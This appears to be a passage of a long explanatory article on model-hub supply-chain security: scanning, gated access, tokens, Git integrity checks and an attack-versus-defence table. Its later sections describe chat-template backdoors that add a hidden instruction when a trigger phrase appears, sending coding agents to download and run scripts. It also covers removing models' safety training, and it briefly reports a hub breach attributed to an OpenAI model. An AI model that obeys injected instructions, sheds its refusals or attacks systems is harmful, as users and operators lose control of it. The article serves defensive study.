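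Timing is a harder problem. A scan can take several minutes, and a model with 10,000 downloads a day gets about 35 in any five minutes. If the client waited for the scan, new models would be unavailable during that time, and a scan that got stuck, as JFrog's did, would block a model indefinitely. If the client downloaded the model without waiting, the scan would not protect the first users. A warning that the scan has not finished would let users decide whether to continue, but it would not help on a server where nobody reads the messages.

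Scanners also improve after a user downloads a file. Protect AI added threat definitions after the first Keras flaw became public, so a later scan could flag a model that had passed before. A user with a pinned copy in the cache would not learn of the new result, because the library loads that copy without contacting the hub. To catch the change, the library would have to look up the scan result each time a program loads the model, which would slow loading a little and could not work offline.

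An organisation can handle scan delays and false alarms more easily with a proxy such as Cloudsmith's, which can hold a new model until the scan finishes and let an administrator review each false alarm once for everyone. Like a check in the client, though, the proxy works only if the hub reports the scan results accurately.

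## Does the library check the person who is downloading?

`huggingface_hub` does not check the person who is downloading. It sends an access token if the user has logged in, and otherwise sends no account details. The hub decides whether to release the file by checking which account made the request and, for a gated model, whether the publisher has admitted that account. It does not check what the person plans to do with the model. The second half of the 2022 claim, that client libraries ensure the reuser is not malicious, is therefore wrong for Hugging Face.

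In the same paper, Jiang and colleagues write that open hubs distribute models freely to reusers. As examples of misuse, they cite a model that someone trained to be rude and deployed as a chatbot on a web forum, and the use of models to refine phishing attacks. None of the defences they describe would have stopped either. They credit gated and commercial hubs with restricting access to trusted users, but the benefit they name is a lower risk of malicious changes to a model, which concerns the people who upload models rather than those who download them.

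### What the library sends

Users can download an ordinary public model without an account. If they are logged in, the library attaches their access token to every request, even for public models. According to Hugging Face's *Environment variables*, this spares them an error when they request a private or gated model. It also lets the hub link public downloads to an account. Users can limit this by setting `HF_HUB_DISABLE_IMPLICIT_TOKEN=1`, so that the library automatically sends the token only with requests that change something on the hub.

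### A gated download, step by step

A gated model takes more work. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models* and, for the login, Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, the process is as follows:

1. The user logs in to the hub in a browser, opens the model's page and agrees to the publisher's conditions. This gives the publisher the user's username and email address. The library cannot do this step, because the hub accepts access requests only through the browser.
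2. The hub approves the request at once, unless the publisher has chosen manual approval. In that case the request waits until the publisher accepts or rejects it. A rejected user cannot ask again unless the publisher resets the request.
3. The user connects the library to the account. The command `hf auth login` prints a web address and a short code. Once the user has entered the code in a browser and approved the login, the library saves a token on the machine.
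4. The library requests the file and attaches the token. The hub looks up the account and checks whether it has access.
5. The hub releases the file or refuses it. For files in Xet storage, it first exchanges the user's token for a second, short-lived one that works only for that repository and version, as Hugging Face's *Authentication and Authorization* specifies.

The hub, not the library, controls who can download a repository. In Hugging Face's source code from July 2026, the library raises a `GatedRepoError` only when the hub's reply contains the code `GatedRepo`. The hub can return the same status, 401, for a repository that the user is not allowed to see and for one that does not exist. If the reply gives no other reason, the library reports that it could not find the repository and suggests checking the name and the login.

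The hub is the right place for this check. A user could bypass a check in the library by editing the library's code, but that edit would not make the hub send the file.

### Identity, permission and intent

Authentication establishes which account is making the request, and authorisation establishes whether that account may have the file. No major hub appears to judge whether the person means harm.

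Authentication identifies only an account, because a token works for whoever holds it. Hugging Face approves individuals, never whole organisations, but its *User access tokens* page suggests a way for a company to share one approval. An employee requests access to the gated model, then creates a token that can read only that model, and the company's application uses the token. Everyone who uses the application then benefits from the publisher's approval of one employee.

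Publishers can ask users how they intend to use a model. Hugging Face's sample form has a menu with the choices "Research", "Education" and "Other", and a box in which the user promises not to use the model commercially. If approval is automatic, a user who answers falsely still gets access. If approval is manual, the publisher can read the answers and refuse access, but it has to rely on those answers and whatever else it can find out about the applicant.

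Hugging Face's *Organizations* recommends access requests to organisations that need to track who uses a model "due to licensing or privacy issues". Another common use is giving researchers early access before a wider release. Hugging Face does not present gating as a defence against malicious users.

### Conditions that publishers set

Meta has used some of the stricter gates. When it first released Llama 2, people had to apply on Meta's own website. Approval there does not guarantee access on Hugging Face. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user said that Meta's employees decide on access requests and that Hugging Face does not normally intervene.

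Rejected applicants may not learn the reason, since the hub lets publishers leave it out. In August 2026, hallowheart's *Request for reconsideration of gated model access* appealed a rejection for SAM 3, Meta's model for picking out objects in images. The applicant listed an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology and said the model was for non-commercial robotics research. Meta may have objected to the purpose, the institution, the country or something else, so the case does not show that Meta was judging intent.

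A publisher can also require a qualification. The demonstration gate in Hugging Face's *Request access to My-Gated-Model* is for people with a certificate from a research training course. The publisher would have to verify the certificate, because the hub only collects applicants' answers.

Hugging Face itself enforces one location condition. If a publisher adds `extra_gated_eu_disallowed: true` to the description of a gated model, the hub refuses users in the European Union. SeanYoungxh added this line to Tencent's Hunyuan3D-2, a model that turns pictures into 3D objects. The setting helps publishers whose licence excludes the EU. It relies on the user's IP address, which shows roughly where the connection comes from, so a French engineer visiting Japan would pass the check. The setting has no effect on ungated models.

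Other hubs also check accounts and licence terms. In its 2025 releases, kagglehub required a login only for private models and for public ones whose terms the user must accept, such as Google's Gemma. NVIDIA NGC let anyone download some of its models, but required an API key from an NVIDIA account for others, including its NIM containers. On Amazon's JumpStart, a user who accepts a gated model's licence can use the model and train it further, according to AWS's *Restrict access to JumpStart gated models*. A company's administrator can block staff from training it further. These rules control access and licensing, but an attacker with an ordinary account can also accept a licence.

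### Why the check ends at the download

Publishers can withdraw a user's access at any time, but this only stops further downloads. The files already on the user's machine still work.

Cloud services keep copies too. Exoscale, a European cloud provider, asks for a Hugging Face token when a customer sets up a gated model, then runs the model from its own stored copy, according to Exoscale's *deploy gated model*. If the publisher later removed the customer from the access list, the service could technically keep running the model.

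An approved user can also upload their own copy of the model. Hugging Face leaves new repositories ungated by default, so a converted or fine-tuned copy has no gate unless the uploader adds one. Such copies are easy to find. In the forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, someone who had waited a long time for access to Llama 3.1 and 3.2 was advised to look for an ungated version, for example from Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software.

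Many of these copies are legitimate. Meta's Llama licence allows redistribution under certain conditions, and converted versions save other users time. But if a copy is public, rejecting someone at the original repository does little to stop them from getting the model. A licence can forbid copying or some uses, but the publisher has to find violations and ask the hub or a court to act.

### Models with their safety training removed

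Developers train many language models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who download the weights can undo that training. One method, called abliteration, builds on a 2024 finding by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internal computation can determine whether it refuses. Removing that part makes the model much more likely to answer dangerous requests.

Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). That was about 0.2 per cent of the more than three million models on the hub. The count relies on publishers' own tags, so it misses modified models without them. It also doesn't show how many of the original models were gated, so it is better evidence that modified copies spread freely than evidence that people are getting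 around gates.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Because the policy concerns a model's purpose, a general model without safeguards does not clearly break it. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safety training, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Security testers have legitimate reasons to want such a model, but it could also be used for harm. In one set of tests by Anthropic, GLM-5.3, a capable open model, complied with every harmful request after its safety restrictions were removed.

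Hugging Face's enforcement looks inconsistent. In early October, the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 from the account Audnai whose name included "abliterated for offensive cyber". In November, it was still hosting another modified GLM-5.3, from the account dealignai, whose description included "built for offensive cybersecurity". The company did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one and not others.

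Audnai also still offered a modified GLM-5.3 under a less explicit name, and claimed that it refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before they could download it, but this gate was controlled by Audnai, who was distributing the model without safeguards. A gate enforces whatever conditions the publisher chooses, and these may have nothing to do with safety.

A check in the client library would not distinguish a security tester from a criminal, because both send the same kind of request for the same file. The hub can remove the model for both of them, or ask for evidence of who they are and why they need it. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, pointed out that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed makes it easier. Removing a model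 from the hub is therefore still useful, though it doesn't affect copies people already have.

### What a stolen token allows

Tokens also create a risk for the people who download models. How much a thief can do depends on the type of token.

| Token | What the holder can read | What the holder can change |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Everything the account can read, including private repositories of its organisations | Nothing |
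| Write | The same | Every repository that the account may change |
| Fine-grained | Only what the user selected | Only what the user selected |

A stolen read token lets a thief download the private and gated models that the account can access. A stolen write token also lets the thief alter models. Suppose an engineer at a company that publishes models has saved a write token on a laptop, although downloading requires only a read token. The engineer tries a stranger's model and allows its Python code to run. The code reads the token from the disk or the `HF_TOKEN` environment variable and sends it to the attacker. The attacker then uploads altered weights to the company's repository, and the hub accepts them because the token is valid.

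This is why Hugging Face's *Quickstart* advises users to create a read token unless they need to upload something. Hugging Face recommends fine-grained tokens for production systems, but these take more effort to set up, and users can get them wrong. For example, a fine-grained token needs explicit permission to read gated repositories, even if the publisher has approved the account, as a reply in *What boxes to check to access hugging face tokens* explains. In July 2026, Hugging Face added presets such as "Read-Only" to simplify the choice, according to its *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026). Organisations on its paid plans can refuse the broader tokens.

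### How tokens leak

People often accidentally publish passwords and keys in code or data. The security company Truffle Security searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, 187 million files totalling 7.6 petabytes, and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked (Ayrey, 2026, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*). They were in 6,003 datasets, an average of 37 in each. One credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data, which the company estimates covered 3.7 per cent of the world's population.

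The total includes credentials for many services, such as cloud storage and databases, so it is not a count of Hugging Face tokens. GitGuardian's *Hugging Face user access token* reports 114 occurrences of these tokens per million code commits, or about one per 8,800 commits. GitGuardian sells software that detects leaked secrets. Its figure may include tokens that no longer work, and it doesn't show how many had write access.

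Intruders can also steal credentials from the hub. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company replaced the affected credentials after a break-in in July 2026 and advised all users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI attributed the attack to one of its own models (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026), and Ayrey writes that it involved stolen API keys.

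Some newer features shorten the time a thief can use a stolen token. The token from a browser login expires unless the user keeps using the library. Since June 2026, automated systems that publish models have been able to get a short-lived token for each run instead of storing a permanent one. Anyone who finds a leaked token can also ask the hub to cancel it, even if they have no rights over the account. The hub gives the same reply whether or not the token exists, so a thief can't use this service to test stolen tokens. Cancelling a token stops further uploads, but the owner still has to find and reverse any changes the thief already made.

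## How does this differ from downloading a model from GitHub?

Git, the system behind GitHub, checks the hash of everything it downloads, which `huggingface_hub` does not do over HTTPS. But Git does not control how a program opens the model, and it does not ask for permission before the publisher's code runs. Hugging Face's repositories are also Git repositories, so users of either service can get Git's checks by cloning a model (copying its repository with Git). Downloading the file in a browser skips those checks on both services.

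### What Git's hashes cover

Git stores file contents, folder listings and commits as separate objects, and names each one by its hash. GitHub rejects ordinary files above 100 megabytes, so publishers usually store weights with Git LFS (Large File Storage). This extension keeps each large file on a separate server and leaves a small text file, called a pointer, in the repository.

A copy of ResNet-50, an image recognition network, shows the difference in size. The model takes up 94 megabytes and its pointer 133 bytes, according to the file's page on Hugging Face (jmzzomg, *resnet50-onnx / model.onnx*). The pointer has three lines, which give the version of the pointer format, the model's SHA-256 hash and its size. If someone changes one weight in the model, the change affects every level above it:

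1. The model's SHA-256 hash changes, so the pointer has to change too.
2. The new pointer has a new Git hash.
3. The folder listing contains the pointer's hash, so the listing gets a new hash, as does the listing of every folder above it.
4. The commit contains the hash of the top folder's listing, so the commit gets a new hash.
5. Every later commit contains the hash of the one before it, so all of those change as well.

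During a clone, the server sends the objects without their hashes. Git computes each hash and then confirms that it has every object the commit refers to. An altered object gets a different hash, so the expected object is missing and the clone fails. Git LFS then hashes each large file as it arrives and rejects it if the hash differs from the one in the pointer file.

Pinning a revision protects the user more in Git than in `huggingface_hub`. Suppose a model's maker prints the commit hash in a paper. A user who clones the repository and checks out that commit gets the maker's files or an error, even if an attacker controls the host. `huggingface_hub` does not check the files it downloads against the commit hash.

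Most repositories still use SHA-1 for Git's own objects. Since version 2.13, released in 2017, Git has used a form of SHA-1 that detects the known method of making two files with the same hash.

Git also shows the user more than `huggingface_hub` does when a model changes. `git pull`, the command that updates a clone, lists the files that differ. If the owner has replaced old commits instead of adding new ones, Git marks the change as a forced update. Git's output does not show whether the change is harmful. `huggingface_hub` moves to the new version without showing that anything has changed.

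Users can recheck a clone with `git fsck` and `git lfs fsck`. These commands use the hashes stored in the clone, so they work offline, unlike `hf cache verify`, which requests the hashes from the hub.

The main drawback of Git LFS is the disk space it uses. It normally keeps one copy of each large file in its own storage and another in the user's working folder, so a 140-gigabyte model takes up about 280 gigabytes.

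### Signed commits

Git lets people enter any name and email address as the author of a commit, but a signature ties the commit to a key. The commit's hash depends on all the files in the repository, including the weights through their LFS pointers, so one signature proves that someone with the key approved that exact set of files.

Git does not verify signatures during a clone. The user has to obtain the signer's public key and run `git verify-commit`. As with the separate model signing tools, the user must also know whose key to expect.

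In a 2023 study, Jiang and colleagues examined an August 2022 copy of Hugging Face and found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21 per cent). Of the 199 organisations Hugging Face had verified, only two had any repository with signed commits.

That figure is now more than four years old, and a new count of the labels on Hugging Face's website would probably measure something else. The website marks the commit that uploaded the ResNet-50 file as "verified", and the commit message shows that the file was uploaded through `huggingface_hub`. The library sends files to the hub, which creates the commit, so the signature presumably comes from Hugging Face and not from a key on the publisher's machine. GitHub similarly uses its own key to sign changes that people make on its website.

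Such a signature shows that the commit went through the host's systems under a particular account. Someone with a stolen access token would presumably get the same label, but not a signature made with the publisher's own key.

### Permissions and review

Only authorised accounts can change a repository on GitHub or Hugging Face. On GitHub, an organisation can set permissions separately for each repository. On Hugging Face in 2022, a member with write access could change every model the organisation owned. Jiang and colleagues criticised this because people should have only the access they need. Hugging Face has since added a "contributor" role, which lets members change only the repositories they created.

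Permissions show that an authorised account made a change, but that account may have been stolen. In their 2022 study, Jiang and colleagues counted how many Hugging Face repositories each maintainer could change, and found that a small number of people had access to a disproportionate share. An attacker who took over one of those people's accounts could alter hundreds of models.

GitHub projects can require a second person to approve each change before it reaches the main branch. This works much better for code than for weights. A reviewer can read a changed Python file line by line, but if someone replaces a model with another of the same length, the reviewer sees only a changed 64-digit hash in the pointer. The reviewer can ask why the model changed, but has to download and test it to learn more.

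### Digests for release files

Many projects, such as Ultralytics with its YOLO models, publish weights as attachments to a GitHub release. These files are outside the Git history, so Git's hashes do not cover them. Until June 2025, users had to rely on the project to publish a hash.

GitHub now computes a SHA-256 hash, which it calls a digest, when someone uploads a release file. According to GitHub's *Releases now expose digests for release assets*, nobody can change the digest afterwards, and users can find it on the release page, through GitHub's programming interfaces or with its command-line tool. If a downloaded file's hash matches the digest, that shows it is the same file GitHub received.

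A browser does not check a downloaded file against its published digest, so the user has to compute the hash and compare it by hand. The digest also identifies a particular upload, not a filename. Unless the project has locked the release, a maintainer can delete `model.pt` and upload a different `model.pt`, which gets its own correct digest. A user who looks up the digest for each download would not notice the change unless they compared it with one they had saved earlier.

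### What these features leave out

Hashes, signatures, permissions and reviews concern the files and the people who change them. None of these measures tests how the model behaves, so they can all miss a backdoor.

Even an honest publisher's model may not match its description. Jiang and colleagues selected 239 Hugging Face models for three tasks and found 148 with performance claims they could test. They could not reproduce the documented results for many of these, and some models, including ones from major technology companies, differed from their documented accuracy by more than 5 per cent. Differences in test data or settings may explain part of this, so the result is not evidence of tampering. But it shows why Jiang and colleagues went too far in writing that a host's features "ensure that a model is what it seems to be", since a host can at most show that the file is the one the publisher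 uploaded.

### Why the 2022 contrast is blurred

Jiang and colleagues divide model hubs into those that distribute models through client libraries and those that distribute them through GitHub. This division combines two separate questions, where the files are stored and which program downloads them.

Hugging Face is grouped with the client libraries, but it stores models in Git repositories that users can clone without its library. Cloning with Git LFS includes hash checks that Hugging Face's own library does not perform when downloading over HTTPS.

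Downloading a model from GitHub does not always involve Git's integrity checks. PyTorch Hub, which is also a client library, downloads the GitHub repository as a ZIP archive instead of cloning it, so Git never checks the hashes. Digregorio and colleagues found that PyTorch Hub performs no integrity checks of its own.

By default, PyTorch Hub's client rejects a revision that does not match a branch or tag in the named GitHub repository. When someone copies a repository to their own account, creating a fork, GitHub stores the fork's commits together with the original's. Anyone who knows the hash of a commit in the fork can then request it under the original repository's name. A link that appears to lead to a trusted project at a fixed commit may therefore lead to code that the project never accepted. The client's check complements its `trust_repo` option, which checks only the repository's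 name.

ONNX Model Zoo also fits its category poorly. Jiang and colleagues classified it as distributing models through GitHub, but from early 2022 the `onnx` Python package included a client for it, `onnx.hub`.

### How `onnx.hub` worked

The client loaded a model in one line, such as `onnx.hub.load("resnet50")`. The source code published by ONNX, the project that maintains the format, shows these steps:

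1. It downloaded a manifest from the repository, a list of models with their locations and, usually, their SHA-256 hashes.
2. It found the requested name. If the manifest had several versions for different sets of ONNX operations, it chose the newest set.
3. It looked for the model in its cache on the user's disk.
4. If the model was not there, it checked whether the request was for the `main` branch of `onnx/models`, the official repository. For anything else, it warned that the source was not trusted and asked whether to continue.
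5. It downloaded the file.
6. If the manifest gave a hash, it hashed the file and stopped if the two differed. It did this for cached files as well as new ones.
7. It opened the model.

Checking the hash every time was stricter than what `huggingface_hub` does. But the expected hash came from a manifest in the same repository as the models, so the repository's owner could change both. ONNX also described the hash as optional in its documentation for people who build their own collections.

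In *Resnet50 is no longer 'available' through the hub.load() since the model hub revamp*, rchevalier-brainchip reported that the ordinary request for ResNet-50 failed after the zoo's maintainers reorganised its files, because the manifest pointed to a file the server could not find. Requesting the same model at a commit from before the reorganisation still worked. But the client trusted only `main`, so a user who pinned a commit in the official repository would have seen the warning meant for strangers' repositories. The warning was partly justified because of the way GitHub handles forks.

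### Why ONNX removed the client

In March 2026, ONNX published a security advisory, CVE-2026-28500, about the client's `silent` option. With `silent=True`, the client skipped the warning and the confirmation prompt and downloaded from any repository specified in the program. According to GCVE's *GHSA-HQMJ-H5C6-369M* (2026), which reproduces the advisory, the hash check did not help, because an attacker who controlled the repository also controlled the manifest.

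The advisory describes the flaw as "resolved by removing the feature". NVD's *CVE-2026-28500* lists versions up to 1.20.1 as affected, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-28500* (2026) gives 1.21.0 as the fixed version. ONNX's documentation index from July 2026 no longer has a page for the client, but people who run an older version of the package still have the client.

GitLab rates the flaw 8.6 out of 10, which seems high. The `silent` option worked as described, and a program was at risk only if its developer had chosen an outside repository and turned off the warning. The advisory is right that a matching hash doesn't make a model trustworthy when the attacker supplies the manifest. But the hash check still caught damaged downloads and changes to cached files, and removing only the `silent` option, instead of the whole client, would have kept that protection.

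The ONNX Model Zoo, which Jiang and colleagues used as an example of distribution through GitHub, now also has its models on Hugging Face, where they are available through the client library `huggingface_hub`. Its *legacy_models* repository there is 580 gigabytes and has 2,337 commits, at least the latest of which was uploaded with that library.

### One ONNX model, four ways to download it

Suppose a user wants ResNet-50 in ONNX format. To get it with Git, they clone the zoo's repository from GitHub and then request the model separately, because ONNX set up the repository so that a clone contains only pointers:

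```
git lfs pull --include="path/to/resnet50-v1-7.onnx" --exclude=""
```

A user who forgets this step has a file with the right name that contains only three lines of text. Users can also click the download button on GitHub's website, run `onnx.hub` from version 1.20.1 or earlier, or fetch the copy on Hugging Face with `huggingface_hub`. The table shows what each method checks by default, assuming GitHub still serves the file.

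| Question | Git clone with LFS | Browser download | `onnx.hub` | `huggingface_hub`, over HTTPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the file intact? | SHA-1 for Git's objects, SHA-256 for the model | No hash check | SHA-256, if the manifest has it | Size only |
| Which version is it? | Newest commit, with its hash recorded and verified | Whatever the link leads to | Newest on `main` | Newest on `main`, with its hash recorded but not verified |
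| Who made it? | No check | No check | Warning if the source is not `onnx/models` | No check |
| Can it run code? | No check | No check | No check, but the format has no Python code | No check |
| May this user have it? | Login for private repositories | Login for private repositories | Public models only | Login for private and gated models |

HTTPS protects the connection in all four cases. Downloading through the browser gives the weakest integrity protection, although a user can hash the file and compare the hash with the one in the pointer.

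For this model, ONNX's fixed list of operations provides most of the protection against harmful code, although users can install extensions to it. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that the list makes arbitrary code execution unlikely, and note that scikit-learn's developers call ONNX the "most secure solution" for saving models.

A malicious ONNX file could still cause other problems. ONNX (2026) aims to read untrusted files without memory errors, but warns that a hostile file can make some of its tools use up a machine's resources. An ONNX model can keep its weights in a separate file and refer to it by name. ONNX's *External Data Security* describes an attack in which that name is a link to another file on the user's machine, so that ONNX reads or overwrites the wrong data. A Git clone can create such links on the user's disk, while a browser download of a single file cannot.

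Cloning also carries some risk. Git does not normally run code from a repository while copying its files, but a flaw allowed this to happen with some repositories that contained other repositories, until Git's developers fixed it in May 2024.

### What the client library adds

The difference between Git and a client library is larger for models that can contain code. Git delivers a pickle file or a Python script like any other file, and it has no equivalent of the safe loading and consent prompts in Transformers.

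Users can combine the two by cloning a model with Git, checking out a commit they trust, and giving Transformers the path to the folder. Git checks the hashes during the download, and Transformers applies its own checks when it opens the model. This approach needs a recent version of Transformers, because older ones could run code from a local folder without permission.

Few people are likely to do this, because convenience is a big reason they use hubs. All 12 engineers Jiang and colleagues interviewed preferred to get models from hubs rather than GitHub projects, and one described Hugging Face models as "plug and play". The preference is unsurprising, since the researchers recruited them from Hugging Face's most active contributors, but their reasons are practical. Cloning the zoo's Hugging Face repository with all its large files would take more than a terabyte of disk space, because Git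 LFS keeps two copies, while the client library can fetch one model of about 100 megabytes.

### When the host itself is the problem

If the host is compromised, Git's hashes do not protect a first-time user who requests a branch by name. An attacker who controls the servers can create a new commit with altered weights and point `main` to it. Every hash in that commit is correct, so the clone succeeds. `huggingface_hub` would accept the same change, as would `onnx.hub` if the attacker also updated the manifest.

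Someone who cloned the model before the attack is slightly better off, because Git reports a forced update at the next fetch if the attacker has rewritten old commits. But a malicious commit added on top of the existing ones looks like an ordinary update. To detect it, the user needs something from outside the host, such as a commit hash from the maker's own website or a signature from a key the user already trusts.

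## Which attacks do the checks stop, and which get through?

The checks stop changes to a model in transit and, with the right settings, code hidden in its files. Pinned commits and signatures can stop most replacements of a genuine model, but users have to set them up before the attack. None of the checks stops a poisoned chat template, backdoored weights or a compromised client library.

### Attacks and checks compared

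The table shows what each check stops when users apply it well. They run `hf cache verify` before loading the model, and they pin a commit they chose before the attack. They know whose signature to expect and reject unsigned models. They look up the hub's scan results and reject flagged files. "Safe loading" means using up-to-date versions of Transformers and PyTorch, loading only safetensors weights and refusing remote code. In the four rows from "Code in a weights file" to "Backdoored weights", the publisher is the attacker and the first version is already harmful.

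| Attack | HTTPS and size check | `hf cache verify` | Pinned commit | Maker's signature | Safe loading | Hub's scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered in transit | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Partly stopped | Not stopped |
| Altered on the hub | Not stopped | Partly stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Partly stopped | Not stopped |
| Hijacked publisher account | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Partly stopped | Partly stopped | Partly stopped |
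| Reused or lookalike name | Not stopped | Not stopped | Partly stopped | Stopped | Partly stopped | Partly stopped |
| Code in a weights file | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Partly stopped |
| Code shipped with the model | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Partly stopped |
| Poisoned chat template | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
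| Backdoored weights | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Compromised client library | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

Pinning a commit protects against an attacker who hijacks the publisher's account, but not against one who alters files on the hub's servers, because `huggingface_hub`, unlike a Git clone, does not check the files against the commit. A pin also helps if an attacker registers a name that another publisher used before, but not if the user mistakes a lookalike name for the real one.

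`hf cache verify` detects an altered file on the hub only if the attacker left the hub's record of the hash unchanged. A signature doesn't depend on that record, so it stops an attacker who has stolen only a Hugging Face token, but not one who can also sign as the publisher.

Safe loading limits the damage from the attacks in the first four rows. An attacker who replaces a safetensors file cannot make it run code, but can still change the weights.

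The hub's scans can miss even a simple attack. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that was disguised as a language model in March 2026 but contained no real weights. It had 108 downloads in three days. When it was discovered, each scanner had either reported no issue or not finished.

### What a chat template does

A language model takes one continuous text as input, so before every reply a program has to convert the conversation into that form, following instructions in the chat template. For a single question, the result might be a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn and a marker that opens the model's turn. The template is a small program in a language called Jinja2. It can contain conditions and loops, which publishers need for features such as tools and images.

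A GGUF file contains the chat template, the weights and the tokenizer. Model makers usually release full-precision weights, and other people produce the smaller GGUF copies that run on ordinary computers. Someone who makes such a copy can change the template without changing the weights. Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories in April 2026, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026).

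Fogel and colleagues describe a poisoned template with a short formula. Let *m* be the conversation, T the original template, τ a trigger phrase and π the attacker's hidden instruction. The poisoned template T′ produces:

- T′(*m*) = π followed by T(*m*), if the user's latest message contains τ
- T′(*m*) = T(*m*), otherwise

The hidden instruction is added only when the trigger is present. Otherwise the model receives exactly the same text as before, so ordinary testing does not reveal the attack. The instruction is placed before all other text, where instructions from whoever runs the system normally go, and the user does not see it in the chat window.

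### Five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories

Düzgün's scan for the security site Malspark on November 26, 2026, which uncovered the Mir2k account, found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. Two carried a hidden program. The other three had none and targeted coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and can often run commands on the user's machine.

| Account | Models | Downloads | Hidden program | What the template tells the model to do | What the attack still needs |
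|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | Windows trojan | Begin every reply with a command that unpacks the trojan | A user who runs the command |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | None | Download a script and run it | An agent with permission to run commands |

The timdedid template added its instruction, presented as a directive from the system, when a message contained a phrase that begins many ordinary English questions. The three models were identical copies, and the same account had another on Ollama, according to ThreatRoundup.

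The account Mir2k created 14 repositories on November 22. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected companies to release soon. Mir2k uploaded the other two with the trojan and clean templates, then replaced the templates four days later.

Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 "victims", but in the text he says only that the number of affected users is at most the number of downloads. Loading any of these files does no harm by itself, so the true number is probably much lower.

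### Why a correct hash and a code-free loader did not help

A hash check would have passed for all five models, because the attackers uploaded the files themselves. Ollama's automatic check would only have confirmed that the malicious copy arrived intact.

The loaders also worked as intended. Programs such as llama.cpp, which runs GGUF models, process templates in a restricted engine that cannot reach the operating system. The malicious templates stayed within those restrictions. They added text, as templates are meant to do, and relied on a person or an agent to act on the model's reply. Preventing templates from running Python code therefore does not stop this attack.

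The hidden trojan used a separate weakness. A GGUF file's header lists where each tensor begins and ends, and loaders read only those parts. If the last tensor ends at byte 4,000,000,000 of a 4,011,470,000-byte file, the loader ignores the remaining 11.47 megabytes, the size of Mir2k's trojan, without a warning. The size check in `huggingface_hub` also passes, because the hub reports the same total size.

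A loader could catch this by comparing the end of the last tensor with the length of the file. Düzgün points out that the safetensors loader already refuses files with bytes left over. This check protects safetensors users from programs hidden at the end of the file, but not from poisoned templates, because their models' templates are usually stored separately in `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same kind of backdoor in templates distributed with the tokenizer.

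### How well poisoned templates work

Fogel and colleagues, who work for Pillar Security and Fujitsu, tested poisoned templates on 18 models from seven families, using four programs that run models. When a question contained the trigger, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 to 15 per cent. In another test, the models included the attacker's web addresses in more than 80 per cent of triggered replies. The researchers measured no loss of quality when the trigger was absent.

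Agents were also tested on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for measuring whether an attacker can redirect an agent. With the trigger present, the attack succeeded in 69 per cent of cases for GPT-OSS-20B, 61 per cent for Mistral-8B and 19 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.8 per cent. The low figure for Qwen3-8B came from technical problems in how the model produced its answers, not from refusals.

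Existing defences against hidden instructions did little, because they inspect what users type and what agents read from websites or files, and the template adds its text afterwards. In a second set of agent tests, one defence cut the attacks' success rate against Mistral-8B from 83 to 36 per cent, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

The researchers uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face and later removed them. The security scan gave no warning about one of them, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4. A poisoned template contains none of the malware or harmful code that the scanners look for. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus and pickle scanners also raised no alert for the real attacks in November.

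### What a template check could look for

The simplest check is to compare the template with the one from the model's original maker. Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that does this, and an added condition is easy to see in the comparison. But many organisations change templates for good reasons, such as adding their own safety instructions, and the program would flag those changes too.

A client could also warn users when a file's template is not on a list of known templates. The 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 different templates, so a list of their hashes would be tiny. Someone would have to review the templates and add new ones as new models appeared, but that is far less work than reviewing every file.

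A scanner could also search templates for suspicious logic. A poisoned template typically goes through the messages, checks whether the user wrote a particular phrase and then adds an instruction. Legitimate templates often contain each of these steps but don't often combine them. Such a scanner would have caught both poisoned files in the researchers' evaluation, though an attacker who knows the pattern can disguise it. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models locally. Neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

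Any such check has to read the downloaded file. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warned in July 2025 that an attacker can set up a repository so that the website shows a clean template while the download contains a different one.

Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, checks both the template and the end of the file, and can build a clean copy with the same weights. The clean copy has a different hash, so it will fail `hf cache verify` and verification against any signature on the original. An organisation that cleans files this way needs to record their new hashes.

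Malicious templates still appear to be rare. ThreatRoundup reports that Düzgün's scan covered 572,184 templates, or about 114,000 for each malicious model found. *Canary*, an undated web page with no named author, reports 24 malicious templates in 185,000 GGUF models, a rate about 15 times higher. Its count may include research demonstrations, or models that Hugging Face had removed by November. Both scans could also have missed templates with well-disguised logic.

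### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

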